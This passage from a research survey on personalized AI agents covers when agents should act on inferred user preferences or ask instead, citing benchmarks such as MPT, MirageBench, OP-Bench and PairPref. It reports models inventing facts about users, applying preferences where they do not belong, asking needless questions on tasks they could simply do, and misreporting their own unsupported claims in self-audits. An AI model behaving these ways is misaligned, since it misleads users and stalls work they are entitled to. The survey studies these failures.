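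The benchmark has 4,695 cases of three kinds, depending on whether the missing value appears in the history repeatedly, once or not at all. The table shows scores out of 100 for requests with no other hints in the current conversation.

| Model and method | Value appears repeatedly | Value appears once | Value never appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5, PREFINE | 82.3 | 76.2 | 39.9 |
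| Claude Haiku 4.5, full history | 65.5 | 52.2 | 14.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, PREFINE | 79.8 | 75.6 | 29.8 |

When the value never appeared in the history, PREFINE nearly doubled GPT-5's score and more than doubled Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-5 scored between 17.5 and 22.3 with four other ways of searching or storing the history, which suggests that the general description helped beyond giving the model less to read. Even with PREFINE, both models did far worse than when they could copy a value from the history.

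PREFINE's advantage was smaller when the request came with the opening of the current conversation, which gave clues to some of the details. In that setting, GPT-5 scored 68.0 with PREFINE and 63.4 with the best of the other four methods.

These results cover only five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy saving and doing things alone. In the 1,376 cases where the value never appears, the tool isn't always new to the user, who may have used it before without setting that option.

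A more basic limit is that the benchmark assumes preferences transfer from one kind of action to another. Yoon and colleagues built many of the users by combining unrelated conversations, and ensured that choices supporting a preference outnumbered those against it. They then counted economy class as correct for a user with a history of low-cost choices. Nineteen annotators mostly agreed about which choices express a preference about cost, but their agreement doesn't show that the same person would make all of those choices. A real person might eat cheaply to afford a better seat. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents can apply a general rule to a new tool, but it doesn't test whether real people follow that rule.

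MemoryCD has the opposite limitation. Zhang and colleagues studied real customers and found that adding the customers' histories from three other product categories improved GPT-5's ranking of products in a new one. But the model only predicted ratings, rankings and reviews, and never had to act with a different set of tools.

The next table shows what was new in each test. A preference counts as new if neither the training nor the user's history contained it.

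| Test | New user | New preference | New domain | New action space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TidyBot | Yes | No | No | No, only new objects |
| PersonaAgent, ten interactions | Yes | No | No | No |
| PPP, unseen preferences | Yes | Yes, but stated | No | No |
| PPP, editing code | Not isolated | Not isolated | No | Yes |
| PrefIx | Yes | No | Not isolated | Not isolated |
| PersonaMem-v3 | No, long histories | No | Not isolated | Not isolated |
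| MPT, value never appears | No, about 15 conversations | No | Sometimes | New option, sometimes a new tool |

MPT therefore provides the only direct evidence that a preference learned with one set of tools guides action with another, and its users are largely artificial. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists which memories generalise across domains as an open question. A study of real people could partly answer this by recording how they correct an agent that edits their files, then offering them refundable and non-refundable fares. If a rule based on a person's own corrections predicted which fare they chose better than a rule based on somebody else's, the preference would have carried over.

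## When agents act too confidently on weak evidence

An agent that has inferred what a user probably wants still has to decide whether to act on the inference, ask the user, or offer alternatives. Asking is safer, but an agent that checks every detail saves its user little work. The right choice depends on how sure the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When a guess is good enough

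Suppose the right action is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c but reveals the right action. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, acting is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and asking is worth 1 − c. Acting is therefore better only if:

(1 − p)(1 + L) < c

When c is 0.2, the agent needs p above 0.90 to act without asking if L is 1, and above 0.98 if L is 9. The assistant that was 65% sure its user wanted the cheaper hotel should ask in both cases. Watching the user choose more flights wouldn't change this. Even if the assistant became certain that the user was a thrifty traveller, it would be only 80% sure about the hotel, because that is how often thrifty travellers take the cheaper one.

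L is largest for actions that the user can't undo, such as a non-refundable booking, a sent message or a permanent deletion. A few past choices will rarely support 98% confidence about a new task, so an agent should nearly always ask before taking such actions. It can also try to reduce L. If p is 0.90, booking a non-refundable room with an L of 9 is worth 0 on average. If free cancellation lowers L to 1, booking is worth 0.8 before subtracting any extra the room costs, the same as asking.

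Overconfidence does more harm when mistakes are more serious. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, so it acts whether L, the loss from a mistake, is 1 or 9. When L is 1, it loses nothing by acting, because acting and asking are both worth 0.8. When L is 9, acting is worth 0, so the agent loses 0.8 on average by not asking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats calibrated priors as the key to deciding well when an agent should gather more information.

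An agent can know what to do without being sure of the user's preference. For example, if the cheapest hotel is also the most central, it suits both a thrifty traveller and a hurried one. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should act if some action is acceptable under every possible preference, and ask only if there is none. Offering two hotels is a middle course between acting and asking, and it works like a quick question as long as the right hotel is one of the two.

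The penalties for asking and for guessing wrong are harder to set than the formula suggests. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) sets the penalty for a question equal to the value of one more correctly guessed preference. A wrong guess then loses no more than a question would, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the agent guess other preferences. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) instead trains a controller to predict each option's chance of success, how much further interaction it will need, and its risk of a critical error. The options include gathering more evidence and handing over to a person. The controller learns from simulated continuations of a task, and the paper shows that using one random continuation per option can rank the options wrongly. For example, an action that fails badly one time in fifty would look safe in most single trials.

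### Three mistakes with different remedies

Suppose our assistant has still seen only the three cheap evening flights. If it writes that the user loves small family-run hotels, it has invented a preference, which is called over-inference. Comparing the claim with the user's history would catch this error. If the assistant books the cheapest hotel without asking, it has acted on an uncertain preference. The flights suggest that the user likes low prices, but too weakly to justify the booking, and asking the user first would have prevented the mistake.

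Now suppose the user has said they always want the cheapest room, and then asks for a hotel for their parents' golden wedding anniversary. An assistant that books the cheapest room is applying a real preference to a task where it doesn't belong. This is over-personalization, which means using information about a user where it is irrelevant or unwelcome, even if the information is true. More evidence about the user's own taste in hotels wouldn't prevent it.

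### Acting on an uncertain preference

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues at Meta studied what assistants should do as evidence about a user's preference changes. They call a preference established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. They also define five strategies: exploit the preference by acting on it, elicit missing information, confirm that the preference still holds, hedge by offering options, and recalibrate by dropping the old preference.

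In one invented example, a user organises university reunions and prefers three-star hotels. When she wants a room near a cricket ground, the assistant should suggest three-star hotels. Later she says she might spend more on a reunion weekend but hasn't decided, so the assistant should check with her before it draws up a list. Once her preference has changed, a plan based on three-star prices would be out of date.

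To find out which strategies people prefer, the researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages. Three annotators judged each dialogue, choosing between replies that used different strategies. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to each strategy.

| State of the preference | Exploit | Elicit | Confirm | Hedge | Recalibrate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established | 90.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
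| Uncertain | 8.5 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 9.5 |
| Revised | 6.2 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 26.2 |

People clearly wanted the assistant to act on established preferences but not on uncertain or revised ones. They had no clear favourite among the more careful strategies, so the researchers accepted several. The assistant may elicit, confirm or hedge when a preference is uncertain, and may also recalibrate when a preference has been revised.

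They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 25,006 conversational turns with 250 invented users. In one test, each model picked from four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. In another, each model wrote its own reply, and a jury of language models identified the reply's main strategy. The next table gives average percentages.

| Measure | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
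| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable strategy, chosen from a list | 90.3 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| Acceptable strategy, written freely | 83.1 | 36.9 | 47.9 |
| Free replies that mainly exploit the preference | 83 | 59 | 52 |
| Acceptable strategy, written after being told which to use | 96.4 | 93.1 | 94.0 |

When the evidence was uncertain, only 36.9% of free replies used an acceptable strategy. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62%. Models became somewhat more careful as the evidence weakened, but most replies still acted on the old preference. Many of those replies also added a question or an alternative. Counting every reply that contained an acceptable strategy as a success would still put the figure for uncertain preferences at just under half.

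The gap between choosing and writing is probably smaller than the 45 points in the table, because a model that guesses from the list is right half the time. If models guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 82.4% for choosing would mean they recognised a good strategy in about 65% of cases, which is still far above the 36.9% for writing.

The benchmark counts acting on an uncertain preference as a mistake, whatever the stakes. By the formula above, if a wrong suggestion has no penalty and a question has a penalty of 0.2, an assistant should act once it is more than 80% sure. A poor restaurant suggestion comes close to having no penalty. Simulated users' reactions also didn't always match the strategy scores. When preferences were uncertain, these users accepted 66% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies and 52% of GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 used an acceptable strategy more often.

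### Why prompting failed and training helped

Dey and colleagues tried five ways of improving free replies without training: explaining the strategies, telling the model how reliable each preference was, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving worked examples, and picking the best of five replies. None raised the share of acceptable strategies by more than five percentage points in any state. Worked examples produced the largest gains for uncertain and revised preferences, 3.5 and 4.7 points, but lowered the share for established preferences by 3.4 points, which suggests that they made the models more cautious in general.

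Telling a model that a preference was uncertain added only 0.4 points, whereas telling it which strategy to use gave 93.1%. The models could carry out a suitable strategy but didn't work out for themselves which one suited the evidence. None of the five prompts combined the reliability labels with the explanation of when to use each strategy, so this simple remedy remains untested.

Tests on four small open models also suggest that a model's internal representation of the evidence is only weakly linked to the strategy it chooses. A linear probe could read the state of the evidence from a model's activations 80.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, and the upcoming strategy 70.0% of the time, against 20%. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and removing or strengthening the evidence signal had no significant effect on whether the model used an acceptable strategy. By contrast, when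 Tsvilodub and colleagues edited beliefs about travellers inside a model trained with Bayesian teaching, its recommendations often changed.

The researchers then trained these four models with reinforcement learning, scoring each reply. The basic score averaged three ratings: whether the strategy was acceptable, how well the reply was executed, and whether a simulated user accepted it. A targeted version subtracted a penalty:

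0.1 × KL(P ‖ H)

P is the distribution over strategies that a probe reads from the model's activations as the model starts its reply, and H is the distribution of people's choices in the first table. When the preference is uncertain, the penalty is 0.25 if the probe is certain the model is about to exploit it and 0.13 if the probe is certain the model is about to confirm it. When the preference is established, the penalty is 0.01 for exploiting and 0.39 for confirming, so it also discourages needless questions.

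Across the three states, the share of acceptable strategies rose from 48.0% before training to 55.5% with the basic score and 65.5% with the penalty. The version trained with the penalty also lost less on new users and conversations, dropping 6.5 points instead of 11.5. These results show that models can learn to match their strategy to the evidence, but they are weaker evidence that users benefit, because H also determined which strategies counted as acceptable. Adding the penalty raised the share of replies that simulated users accepted only from 43.5% to 48.0%.

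### Inventing facts about a user

*The Personalization Mirage*, by Sun, Zhang and Sheng, introduced MirageBench, which measures over-inference. Each of its 150 invented users reveals three facts. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee. Twelve models each used such facts in six writing tasks. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted every claim about the user and sorted them by whether they restated a fact, took one reasonable step beyond it, relied on a stereotype or had no basis.

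The last two groups count as unsupported, and together they made up between 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 49% (Qwen3 8B) of each model's claims. Most of the unsupported claims were inventions rather than stereotypes. A person who labelled 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported, so the judge seems to apply the definition reliably. The rate of unsupported claims depended heavily on the task.

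| Task | Unsupported claims (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Describe the user's home | 57.8 |
| Write a recommendation letter | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8 |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5 |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0 |

One objection is that some tasks encourage the model to make up details. The first prompt asks what the model thinks the user's home looks like, so the user is requesting a guess. The letter has to be convincing, but the model has only three facts about work and hobbies to draw on. The judge also counts claims that the task takes for granted, such as the claim that someone who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. Sun, Zhang and Sheng acknowledge that this makes the rates on such tasks an upper bound.

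The objection explains only part of the result. Without the home and letter tasks, about 34% of the remaining claims are still unsupported. The gift task is the best test because a model can answer it from a stated hobby, for example by choosing a chalk bag for a climber. Even there, 27% of the claims had no support. When the researchers asked models to list what they could reasonably infer, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Models seem much better at judging what the evidence supports when that is their whole task than when they are writing something else.

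Asking a model to check its own reply for unsupported claims is a possible safeguard, but the results are a poor way to compare models. Qwen3 8B classed 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge classed 49% of them as unsupported, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 reported 58%, and the judge found 43%. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so the true correlation may not be negative, but there is no sign that models with lower self-reported rates are safer. The mismatch is probably because some models label their own guesses more strictly than others.

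Self-audits are more useful for comparing replies from the same model. When one reply had an above-median rate of unsupported claims and the other did not, the audit ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A developer could use these audits to decide which of a system's replies to check first.

Invented facts do more damage if an agent stores them. In a small pilot with two users, GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time. The prompt had models keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, which encouraged growth, but the user's later description should have led the model to revise this entry. Sun, Zhang and Sheng recommend labelling each entry as stated, inferred or unsupported.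 *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also recommends letting users see which information a system was told and which it inferred, because they may accept one and object to the other.

### Using a true preference where it does not belong

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests how having a memory affects assistants. Its 1,700 test cases draw on long conversations with 20 users. Some cases ask about something unrelated to the user's interests, such as the difference between two web protocols when the user mostly talks about cooking. Others test whether the assistant agrees with users' false statements or gives nearly the same answer to different questions.

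All six models did worse with each of four memory systems than with no memory, by 26% to 61%. On entirely unrelated questions, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a system that also builds summaries of the user. A near-perfect score without memory is almost automatic, because the assistant has nothing personal to bring up. The gap between the two memory systems is more informative, since it suggests that a richer picture of the user can make the misuse of memory worse.

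Hu and colleagues explain the problem in two steps. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The first step is well supported, but the evidence for the second is only suggestive, because heavy attention to a memory doesn't prove that the memory caused the bad answer.

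Better retrieval alone is unlikely to be enough, because some misleading memories closely resemble the question. The researchers therefore tested five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. Reminders, worked examples and one condensing method improved scores by up to 20%, but often weakened the assistant's ability to recall and use information about the user, by up to 8.5%. Asking the model to criticise the retrieved memories, or using the other condensing method, preserved that ability but improved scores by at most 6.7%.

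Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, found a similar trade-off on PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues' test of how models handle irrelevant stored facts. Leaving out memories that didn't resemble the question cut the share of answers that misused personal facts from 56% to 24%, but raised the share that failed to use a helpful memory from 23% to 71%. Grouping all the memories under headings such as health, finance and family reduced misuse by only 8.8 points, but with no loss of helpful use. Neither method gives the model information it lacks, such as the fact that a trip is for the user's parents.

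### Newer models and real users

The models in these studies are no longer the latest, and OP-Bench's are the oldest. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. It uses 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford it in the first situation, but in the second, the credit on their wristband covers only coffee from the self-serve urn.

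Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from a list in both situations, but when it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. When the eight models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 4% to 18%. Models still made this mistake on pairs where they had chosen correctly from the list both times, so newer models show the same gap between recognising the right reply and writing it that Dey and colleagues found.

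The scoring excluded pairs in which an answer offered both options without committing, although people often like hedged replies. At most 18% of pairs were missing for any reason, so the exclusions can't explain the overall pattern. A stricter prompt, which explained that a true preference may not apply, helped GPT-6 Astra more than prompting had helped in Dey and colleagues' tests. The model's success rate rose from 18% to 27%, but it still applied the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs. A relevance filter would not have helped, because the preference is on topic in both situations.

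Language models judged the answers in all of these tests, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had users judge them. Its 87 participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with their memories and one without. The table shows their preferences under three sets of instructions to the model.

| Instructions about memory | With memory (%) | Without memory (%) | About the same (%) |
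| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use it only if it clearly helps | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use it where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Memory brought no clear benefit, and pushing the model to use it made people like the answers less. The study used the questions on which memory changed the answer most, so differences in everyday use are probably smaller. Results varied by model. With the middle instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48% to 37%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (60% to 31%). Answers that assumed too much about the user tended to lose.

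Automated judges favored answers that used memory more than the users did. On pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67% of the time. This gap is a reason to distrust high win rates from automated judges, including those that Wang and colleagues reported for their adapters. A developer who trained an agent to score well with such a judge could increase over-personalization.

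Switching memory off would create the opposite problem, because agents would not act on users' preferences. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) found that models often recall a preference correctly but fail to adapt their behaviour to it, especially in health and emotional matters.

### Asking when the answer is already clear

Agents can also be too cautious. Li and colleagues tested the rule about shared actions on 4,320 problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's ranking is incomplete. In half of them, the model could act immediately. In the rest, it had to ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement that no option could meet. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 93% of the time. It made 303 errors on problems where it should have acted (14% of them) and 18 on the others (less than 1%). Claude 5 Sonnet's errors were split similarly.

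The tasks here differ from those behind the earlier findings, which seem to show the opposite. Li and colleagues' prompts made the model choose explicitly between acting and intervening, whereas an assistant that writes freely must first detect that there is a choice. The form of the request mattered even within their study. On a separate set of paired problems, specifying exactly what the answer should contain raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right from 77% to 98%. A general instruction to be more careful is therefore a poor remedy, since it could reduce rash actions in one setting and add needless questions in another.

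The two errors are seldom equally bad. If c is 0.2, asking an unneeded question loses 0.2. Taking a wrong action instead of asking loses 1.8 if L is 1, as much as 9 unneeded questions, and 9.8 if L is 9, as much as 49.
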